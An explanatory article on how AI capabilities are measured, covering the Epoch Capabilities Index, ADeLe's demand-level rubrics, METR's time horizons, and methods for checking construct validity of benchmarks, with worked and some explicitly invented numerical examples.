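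The numbers on this scale mean little by themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which published the original version of the method, estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 1.81. GPT-5's number was 46% higher than Claude's on that scale and is 15% higher on the present one.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* also says that single values are meaningless in isolation, but it describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. That equality depends on the choice of an S-shaped curve. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady progress on Epoch's scale would therefore be exponential progress on METR's, and the benchmark scores don't determine which scale is natural.

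### What a general index leaves out

The index is a poor guide to any specific capability, because models with the same value can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 performs on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models tended to have higher values for software engineering than their general values, and lower values for mathematics, although the gap in mathematics had become small for some recent models.

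A model with a general ability value of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, but if its ability on that kind of puzzle is closer to that of a model at 145, it will score about 48%. Two models with nearly equal general values have differed clearly in how well they did real work.

The general index contains almost no direct evidence about some capabilities. Its benchmarks include hardly any tests of cybersecurity, for example, so Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a version for that capability. A regulator could infer from a general value of 160 that a model is strong in other areas, but would learn little about whether it could break into computers.

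The domain versions also can't show which fields are improving fastest, because Epoch scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Mathematics and programming therefore appear to advance at the same rate over the long run, even if models are improving faster in one than in the other.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't fully capture what a model is capable of. They chose one to find out whether even the simplest version would be useful. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, which aims to capture a broad ability rather than particular skills, and warns that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being excellent in its field. It also acknowledges that developers can get values that are too high by tuning models to well-known benchmarks.

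The main argument for the index is that a single benchmark is too narrow to track progress for long. A benchmark that separates today's models may be impossible for older ones and too easy for the next generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* stresses that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This matters because most models have scores on only a few. The original data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so the statistical model has to compensate for the missing scores.

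Ho and colleagues also checked the index against results they had not used to build it. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The typical figure for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but they had only a small number of models in common with METR's data, and a high figure is easier to get by chance with fewer models. This is good evidence that the index captures something broader than most single benchmarks do, at least for software tasks like METR's.

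For someone interested in a specific capability, the index may be most useful as a baseline. If a model scores far from what its general value predicts, the difference points to something specific about the model or the test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code than into images, but practice on similar programming problems could have produced the same pattern.

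## Scales that state ability as the demands a system can meet

The Epoch Capabilities Index and similar scales depend on which systems and tests are in the sample. Evaluators can avoid this by rating in advance how much of a capability each item requires, on a fixed scale. This rating is the item's demand level, and a system's ability is the demand level it can meet, like the maze solver's 10 cells per side. This method needs results from only one system, but evaluators have to work out the demand level of each item.

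### Measurement layouts

Most items demand several things at once, so a single failure has several possible explanations. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) narrows these down by combining results from items with different demands. One capability it considers is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight.

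Suppose an agent has to fetch a reward from behind a wall, which demands both navigation and object permanence. Before the test, an evaluator assumes a 50% chance that the agent has each ability, independently of the other. An agent with every ability an item demands succeeds 90% of the time, and any other agent succeeds 5% of the time. If the agent fails, the chance that it has each ability falls to 36%. The evaluator then puts the reward in plain view at the end of an equally difficult route, and the agent reaches it. The chance that it can navigate rises to 91%, while the chance that it has object permanence falls to 13%, even though the second item didn't test object permanence.

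Burden, Voudouris and colleagues build this reasoning into measurement layouts, which are networks of probabilities that link a system's capabilities and an item's demands to the chance of success. Software uses a layout to estimate all the capabilities together, and can then predict success on a new item whose demands are known. But experts have to design each network and rate the items, so the method is hard to extend to thousands of varied questions.

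### Eighteen rubrics

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, replaces the expert raters with a language model. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. A classic false-belief story might be rated level 4 for modeling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

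Eleven of the rubrics cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make items harder without requiring more of any capability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in books, and volume is how long the item takes to work through. Zhou and colleagues included these to account for contamination and for items that bundle many small tasks. They also record each item's unguessability, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

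To make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in natural science, they tie every scale to how rare success is among people. An item is at level l if l is the lowest number for which a random group of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who solves it. (The paper has "highest" instead of "lowest", but every larger group would qualify too.) If a share p of people can solve the item, a group of n people meets the condition when

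1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The table shows what this implies for p at each level.

| Level | Size of group | Share of people who could solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | below 0.03% |

The researchers estimated how rare success is at each level without giving the items to 10,000 people. For the knowledge scales, they had in mind five stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and education statistics suggested that each further level made success about ten times rarer. They applied the same tenfold step to the other scales as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to future work.

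The paper also describes the scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. This is true only if one counts demand in factors of ten, because the paper defines the levels so that success at level 6 is about a thousand times rarer than at level 3. The paper acknowledges in its supplement that the choice of scale for a hidden property is arbitrary.

### How good are the ratings?

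GPT-4o rated 16,108 items, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on all 18 rubrics. To check the ratings, five of the paper's coauthors rated 50 items per rubric, with three people rating each item. They discussed the items on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random ratings would give. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings.

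By convention, a value above 0.7 is good, but on a six-level scale the index can be high even when raters disagree. Under its usual formula, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83. GPT-4o's ratings can therefore separate easy items from hard ones, but an item rated 3 could easily have been rated 2 or 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, so the same misunderstanding could affect both its ratings and its answers. For example, a model that overlooks a difficulty in a question might rate it as easy and then get it wrong. The supplement reports little sign of this. The correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with people and its wrong answers averaged −0.06 across the rubrics. It ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 for individual rubrics, but with 50 items each, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 or more.

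Ratings by DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different developer, led to nearly the same predictions of which items a model would solve. The results therefore don't depend on GPT-4o's quirks, though the two models may share some errors. When GPT-4o and the human raters differed by two or more levels on an item's main demand, GPT-4o's rating was higher. It gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it a 0, presumably because biology belongs under natural science. Such mistakes inflate ability estimates, since a model that solves an overrated item gets credit for meeting a demand the item didn't have.

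### From answers to an ability level

ADeLe turns a system's answers into an ability level in five steps:

1. Give the system all the items and mark its answers.
2. Choose one demand. For each level l from 1 to 5, keep only the items that are rated exactly l on that demand and no higher than l on any of the other 17.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining items that the system solved at each level.
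4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
5. Take the area under the curve, from level 0 upward, as the system's ability.

The second step excludes an item from an ability's curve if the item places a larger demand on another ability. For example, failing an item rated 2 for logic and 5 for medical knowledge is weak evidence about logic, so the item doesn't count toward the logic curve. Keeping only items with no other demands would leave hardly any. The second step leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items for estimating knowledge of natural science.

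If d is the demand level, the curve and the area under it are

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − θ)))

area = ln(1 + e^(kθ)) / k

Here θ is the level at which the system succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness of the curve. If θ is 4.3 and k is 1, the area is 4.31, which is practically the same as θ. An ability of 4 therefore means that the system solves about half of the items at level 4. The two measures differ for weak systems. If θ is 0.5, with the same k, the area is 0.97. The area has the advantage of never being negative.

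The paper's 2025 preprint shows why an ability estimate is more stable than an average score. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the natural science items and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

The estimated ability can still depend on which demands occur together, because the second step keeps ties. A system with an ability of 6 in logic and 3 in natural science, and a steepness of 1 for both, would meet a level 4 logic demand 88% of the time and a level 4 science demand 27% of the time. If half of the level 4 logic items also demand level 4 science, and the system has to meet both demands to solve them, it will solve only about 56% of the level 4 logic items. Its logic ability, as read from the curve, would then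 be a little over 4 instead of 6. The supplement acknowledges that the method depends on such correlations between demands.

The strongest models have some abilities above 5, but the rubrics don't distinguish levels beyond 5, so these values come from extending the curve. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half of the weight in the fit. By their definition of the levels, finding one person who could solve a level 20 item would take a group of 10²⁰ people, and even level 10 would take more people than there are on Earth. An estimated ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

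### Can a strength offset a weakness?

A system's abilities on the 18 scales form a profile, which evaluators can compare with the demands of a new item. In the preprint's example, a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The researchers predict failure because the item requires level 4 in the second ability and the system is only at level 2. With a steepness of 1, the system would meet that demand about 12% of the time. Raising its second ability to 6 would increase this to 88%, but raising any of the others would not reduce the shortfall.

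This prediction assumes that the other abilities can't make up for the second. The system's chances of meeting the four demands individually are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If it must meet all four and these chances are independent, its chance of solving the item is their product, about 7%. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, their average, 67%, might be the better guide.

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of averaging such chances on the real data: the plain average, the geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lowest values, and a compromise between the two. The compromise was slightly better than the other two at ranking items by how likely a model was to solve them. It would give the item in the example about a 57% chance of being solved, so it would not clearly predict failure.

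Results from one of the 15 models suggest that several demands together can make a problem harder than any one of them would alone. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Items in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems, typically demand about level 4 in such abilities. With a steepness of 1, the model would have a better than even chance of meeting each demand separately, but about a 20% chance of meeting all three. It solved 13% of the problems.

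Whether a strength can offset a weakness probably varies between items, and a single set of demand ratings can't represent an item that has two quite different solutions.

### What the benchmarks demanded

The same Qwen model solved 90.5% of GSM8k, so one could cite its scores to argue either that it can reason or that it can't. The ratings largely resolve the contradiction, because a typical GSM8k problem demands only levels 2, 1 and 0 in the three kinds of reasoning. The model scored lower on GPQA (59%) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (62%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

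Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of their 20 benchmarks measured what its creators claimed. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to a demand if its items averaged at least level 2 on that demand, with a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it covered a range of levels. They counted it as specific if its items averaged below level 2 on every demand it was not supposed to measure.

No benchmark did well on both criteria. Six were not sensitive to any demand. Of the other 14, nine were sensitive only to demands outside their stated targets, and five were sensitive to some of their stated targets. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was sensitive to one of its six stated targets, knowledge of applied science. MedCalcBench is presented as a test of medical calculation, but the only demand it covered widely enough was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a text.

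The audit is good evidence that an average score on these benchmarks mixes several demands, but weaker evidence that any one benchmark measures the wrong thing. If every logic item in a test were at level 4, the test would fail the sensitivity criterion, even though nobody could do well on it without logic. It could show whether a system reaches level 4, but it couldn't distinguish a system at level 1 from one at level 2. The researchers also chose the thresholds of 2 and 1 themselves, and decided how to translate each benchmark's claims into their 18 categories.

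### What size and reasoning training changed

In the 15 profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and the versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and at modeling other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. The finding about other minds is the least certain, because it rests on only about 300 items. Size had diminishing returns, with Llama's abilities barely increasing from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters.

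All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier. The newest model mentioned in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, is GPT-5, from August 2025. Since o1 solved 84% of the items, much stronger models would probably fail too few for a curve to show their limits. The preprint suggests a second set of rubrics for items rated 5+, which would extend the scales to level 10.

### Predicting success on new items

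If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will solve. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a small program to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability. They compared it with a program that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The supplement adds a much simpler predictor, which uses only GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

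The table shows the chance that each predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would give 0.50. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
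| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The demand ratings did at least as well as the fine-tuned model everywhere, and training the program took four seconds instead of 300 hours. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they were off by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

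On new benchmarks, however, all the rubrics together improved on the single difficulty rating by only 0.05. The ratings' predictive power on an unfamiliar benchmark therefore comes mostly from how hard its items are in general. Rating the demands separately improves predictions more on familiar tasks, and it can suggest why a model fails, which a single rating can't.

Microsoft describes the predictions for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to come from the measure used in the table, which is not the share of correct predictions. For GPT-4o, the measure was 0.88 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

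### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

The levels describe how rare success is among people, and different things may be hard for a language model. Few people know how to serve court papers on a university in another state, but a model may have been trained on many explanations of the rules. GPT-4o correctly answered a question about this, which both it and the human raters had rated level 5. It failed a level 3 question about the order of a politician's jobs, although the question included a short biography. The supplement calls successes like the one on the level 5 question strange, and suggests that either the ratings are wrong or something outside the 18 demands affected the result.

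Overall, though, the human-based levels predict what is hard for these models. For each of 18 demands, Zhou and colleagues took only the items on which that demand was at least as high as all the others. Success became less likely as the demand rose in every case except spatial reasoning. The relation was also weak for everyday knowledge, social science and modeling other minds. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of suitable items, but the relation may also be weak for the two kinds of knowledge because facts few people know can be common in training data. Evaluators can at least detect such a mismatch, because the curve for that demand will be nearly flat.

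Other organizations also use human abilities as a reference. The OECD's 2025 AI Capability Indicators describe five levels in each of nine areas, such as language and problem solving, with human-level ability at the top. Experts place AI systems on these scales by judging the available evidence, whereas ADeLe calculates a level from answers to individual items. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework divides intelligence into separate abilities and compares AI systems with people. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, by Morris and colleagues, defines levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" by the percentage of people a system outperforms. Such a scale can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone. ADeLe could in principle, but it would need harder items than it has now.

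### Time as the only demand

METR's time horizon is a demand scale with a single demand, the time people take to complete a task. Hours are easier to understand than rubric levels, and METR measures how long people take instead of estimating how many could succeed.

METR first pays people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. According to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits the curve

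P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, t is the length of the task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which P is 50%. β controls how much P falls each time t doubles. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same method ADeLe uses for each of its demands.

By this measure, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes in early 2025. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year.

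The newest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but models soon solved most of those too. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that the newsletter Understanding AI gives as 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

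With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the fitted curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, the longest in the test. The curve reaches 50% at about 20 hours if β is 0.6, and at about 27 hours if β is 0.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curve lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The correction had less effect on older models, which fail plenty of tasks.

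METR also reports some results late and may skip some releases, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The latest point on Poleg's chart of METR's record values, in *The Task Horizon*, is from April 2026, so the values above are of little use for judging models released since then.

Researchers also disagree about what the time horizon measures. A task can take people a long time because it is difficult or because it has many easy steps. ADeLe treats time as volume, an extra feature that makes items harder without requiring more of any capability, whereas METR uses time as the main scale. If ADeLe is right, a long time horizon might mainly show that a model rarely makes mistakes.

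The published values allow a rough test of this. Suppose a model's only problem were occasional slips, equally likely at every point in a task and impossible to correct. Its chance of success would then be

P = e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of slips. Under this formula, a model that succeeds half the time on 14.5-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.7 hours. But METR's estimate of the length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time was only about one hour. The model failed too many short tasks for accumulated slips to be the whole explanation, so some tasks must have been hard for reasons other than their length. The finding by Ho and colleagues that a general capability index explains most of the variation in time horizons also suggests that the horizon reflects more than reliability.

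The choice of tasks also matters. METR acknowledges that its new task set slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and that updating the set showed the importance of defining which tasks the result should cover. A time horizon of 16 hours for software tasks doesn't mean that a model can do half of all jobs that take a person 16 hours. Poleg makes the same point about the chart. The 16 hours is also the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

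The human times are also biased, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in four hours, and the other two are still working when their eight hours run out. METR would record the task as four hours long, although a typical person would need more. If this happens mostly with difficult tasks, their recorded times will be too short, and the ability of a model that solves them will be underestimated.

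## Checking that a measurement tracks the capability it names

A test can put models at stable levels on a well-defined scale and still measure something other than the capability in its name. A maze test, for example, might mostly measure how well models handle multiple-choice questions. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how to establish a test's construct validity, which is whether it measures the construct it is named after.

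### Three accounts of validity

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. Someone with strong reasoning ability, for instance, should be good at continuing number sequences and tend to have a good working memory, but need not be especially good at reading emotions. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these predictions.

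Samuel Messick (in 1989) and later Michael Kane were more concerned with how people use a test. They held that an evaluator has to use evidence to justify a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Maze scores might be enough to choose between two warehouse robots, but not to call either one a good planner.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account is the simplest and most demanding. Under it, a reasoning test measures reasoning ability only if that ability exists and changes in it cause changes in test scores, just as temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury in a thermometer.

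Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits AI best at present, partly because it doesn't require capabilities to exist as causes inside a model. Messick and Kane's account doesn't either, but it gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a network. Networks should also be easier to test on AI than on people, because evaluators can give the same model as many tests as they like.

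In Freiesleben's procedure, evaluators write down the network before they build any tests. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and explains the correlations among those abilities with a general factor. Evaluators then build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score correlates with other scores as the network predicts.

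The check can fail. Some studies suggest that language models can reason very well but have very poor working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. Either a test is faulty or the theory doesn't fit language models, and the correlations can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first because benchmark design is still immature, but evaluators who always blame the test can never discover that the theory is wrong.

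Borsboom's best reply is that correlations are "not enough, no matter what their size", because two different properties could have the same place in a network. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so tests that measured only the benefits of size would correlate with one another, much as tests of reasoning and working memory should. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would also produce the predicted correlations, so checking them is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Evaluators can also run causal tests without settling what exists inside a model. For example, if practice with multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects raises a model's maze score, that score depends partly on the format.

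A defender of Messick and Kane could reply that a network may explain what a score means without justifying any decision based on it. Freiesleben concedes that the network account would need their ideas if attention turned to the legal and ethical effects of scores. That has already happened. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A regulator has to know whether a score justifies extra obligations, and correlations among benchmarks can't show that.

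### Two capabilities in two formats

On any of these accounts, it is a bad sign if two tests of the same capability disagree because they present their questions differently. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described how to check for this by measuring every trait with every method and comparing all the correlations.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure planning and arithmetic in 100 models of similar size. The planning items are mazes and the arithmetic items are long sums. Each capability has a multiple-choice test and a test in which the model writes out its answer. The table uses invented figures to show how the four sets of scores correlate.

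| | Mazes, multiple choice | Mazes, written | Sums, multiple choice | Sums, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, multiple choice | – | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Mazes, written | 0.45 | – | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Sums, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.35 | – | 0.45 |
| Sums, written | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | – |

The two maze tests correlate at only 0.45, while tests of different capabilities in the same format correlate at 0.80. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the multiple-choice mazes should therefore be about 0.80 standard deviations above average on the multiple-choice sums, but only 0.45 above average on the written mazes. This means the multiple-choice maze test predicts arithmetic in the same format better than it predicts planning in a different one. If the tests measured what their names suggest, the two maze tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with any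 other test.

With 100 unrelated models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.28 to 0.59 for the lower correlation and from 0.72 to 0.86 for the higher one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 20 models, the intervals would overlap. The intervals for 100 models would also be wider if many of the models were variants of the same few, as on most leaderboards.

### Splitting the variance

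To find out how much each influence contributes, the evaluator can treat a score as a sum:

score = general ability + capability + format + wording + chance

General ability is whatever helps a model on all four tests. Capability is the extra skill at mazes or at sums, and format is the extra skill at choosing or at writing out answers. Suppose these parts are independent and equally important in all four tests, and each set of scores has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the total variance of the parts they share:

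- Different capability and different format: general = 0.35
- Different capability, same format: general + format = 0.80, so format = 0.45
- Same capability, different format: general + capability = 0.45, so capability = 0.10

The remaining 0.10 comes from wording and chance, which two more tests can separate. If a second multiple-choice maze test, with new mazes but the same wording, correlates with the original at 0.96, then chance, including the choice of mazes, accounts for 0.04. If a third test with new mazes and new wording correlates with the original at 0.90, wording accounts for the other 0.06.

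Format accounts for 45% of the differences between models on the maze test, general ability for 35%, planning for 10%, wording for 6% and chance for 4%. Ordinary error bars would reflect only the 4% due to chance. If both multiple-choice tests used the same instructions, the effect of those instructions would be counted as an effect of format, which is one reason to write separate instructions for each test.

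Mixing small and large models in a sample can hide this pattern. If the standard deviation of general ability is three times as large in the mixed sample, its variance rises ninefold, from 0.35 to 3.15, and the total variance rises from 1 to 3.80. The next table shows the correlations in each sample and the correlations that would remain in either one if the evaluator could subtract general ability from every score.

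| Pair of tests | Models of similar size | Small and large models | General ability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format, different capability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Same capability, different format | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Both different | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0 |

In the mixed sample, the two maze tests correlate at 0.86, but even tests that share neither a capability nor a format correlate at 0.83. The maze tests' agreement is therefore almost no evidence that either one measures planning, and an evaluator who checked only that agreement might declare both valid without good reason.

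Subtracting general ability can also mislead. Larger models may really be better at planning, in which case the subtraction removes part of what the evaluator wanted to measure. If most of the tests are multiple choice, an estimate of general ability based on them will include some skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

Kearns is optimistic that many flawed benchmarks together can give a good estimate of a capability, by the law of large numbers. Averaging reduces the effect of flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not flaws they share. In the invented example, averaging a hundred multiple-choice maze tests with different wordings would remove nearly all the effects of wording and chance, but the share of the variation in scores due to format would rise from 45% to 50%. Averaging ten maze tests in ten unrelated formats would cut that share to about 9%.

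### The same check on real benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to existing benchmarks, which don't pair every capability with every format. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on how the answers were formatted. They then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

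Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. The researchers then fitted item response models to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers held out from the fitting. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The distinction between reasoning and knowledge therefore did not help predict the answers.

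The method can detect a clear distinction between abilities. Some benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. When one benchmark of each kind was paired, treating the two as measuring separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless ones.

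A shared format predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The researchers sorted the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal by format into multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. In a regression predicting the strength of the correlation, a shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept had one of 0.138. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

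These results are less conclusive than those of a crossed experiment would be. The open models alone ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. The wide range of models could therefore have hidden a real distinction between reasoning and knowledge, as in the mixed sample above. The finding about format is harder to explain that way, because a general advantage should raise the correlations between benchmarks whether or not they share a format. But benchmark makers don't assign formats at random, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from other features that benchmarks with the same format have in common.

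The correlations can also expose a problem in a single benchmark. DecodingTrust-Fair is supposed to measure bias. It asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and penalizes predictions that differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may therefore score worse. The benchmark's rankings correlated negatively with rankings on knowledge benchmarks, and this relationship was stronger than the one with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The researchers also confirmed a 2023 finding by Burnell and colleagues that accuracy on BBQ, another bias test, is closer to a measure of reasoning than of bias.

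### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Benchmark makers rarely report enough for a reader to judge validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

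| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose evidence was that the tasks came from real work, or that the authors thought their design captured users' intentions better. The 35.2% is closer to the share of papers whose checks could have revealed a problem like the one in the maze example, although comparing two benchmarks in the same format wouldn't reveal it. Definitions were also weaker than the first row suggests, because 47.8% of them were for concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as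 harmlessness.

Many papers also used items chosen for convenience. Of these papers, 12.3% used only readily available data, and another 27.0% used it in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers.

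The percentages are approximate. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covers only what the papers reported, and some makers may have run checks they didn't report. Even so, only about one paper in six used statistics to compare results, and the reviewers are very unlikely to have missed enough statistical tests to explain such a low share.

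More than a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output, such as computer-readable lists. Producing it can itself be hard for a model, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately.

### From one score to several claims

A benchmark that poorly supports its headline claim may still support a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore assess each claim instead of the whole benchmark. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is much stronger evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, which an evaluator could test directly, than that it reasons like a human expert.

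Their procedure is to check whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then whether the test measures that same criterion or construct. If the test measures something else, they check whether the inference depends on a construct in between. The table shows these checks for GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence it mainly needs |
|---|---|
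| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The items cover those subjects, and the result holds on other question sets |
| A model with a higher score will do better on PhD qualifying exams | Models' scores on the two tests actually go together |
| The model can reason scientifically | The scores agree with other tests of scientific reasoning, and do not mostly reflect something else, such as memory |

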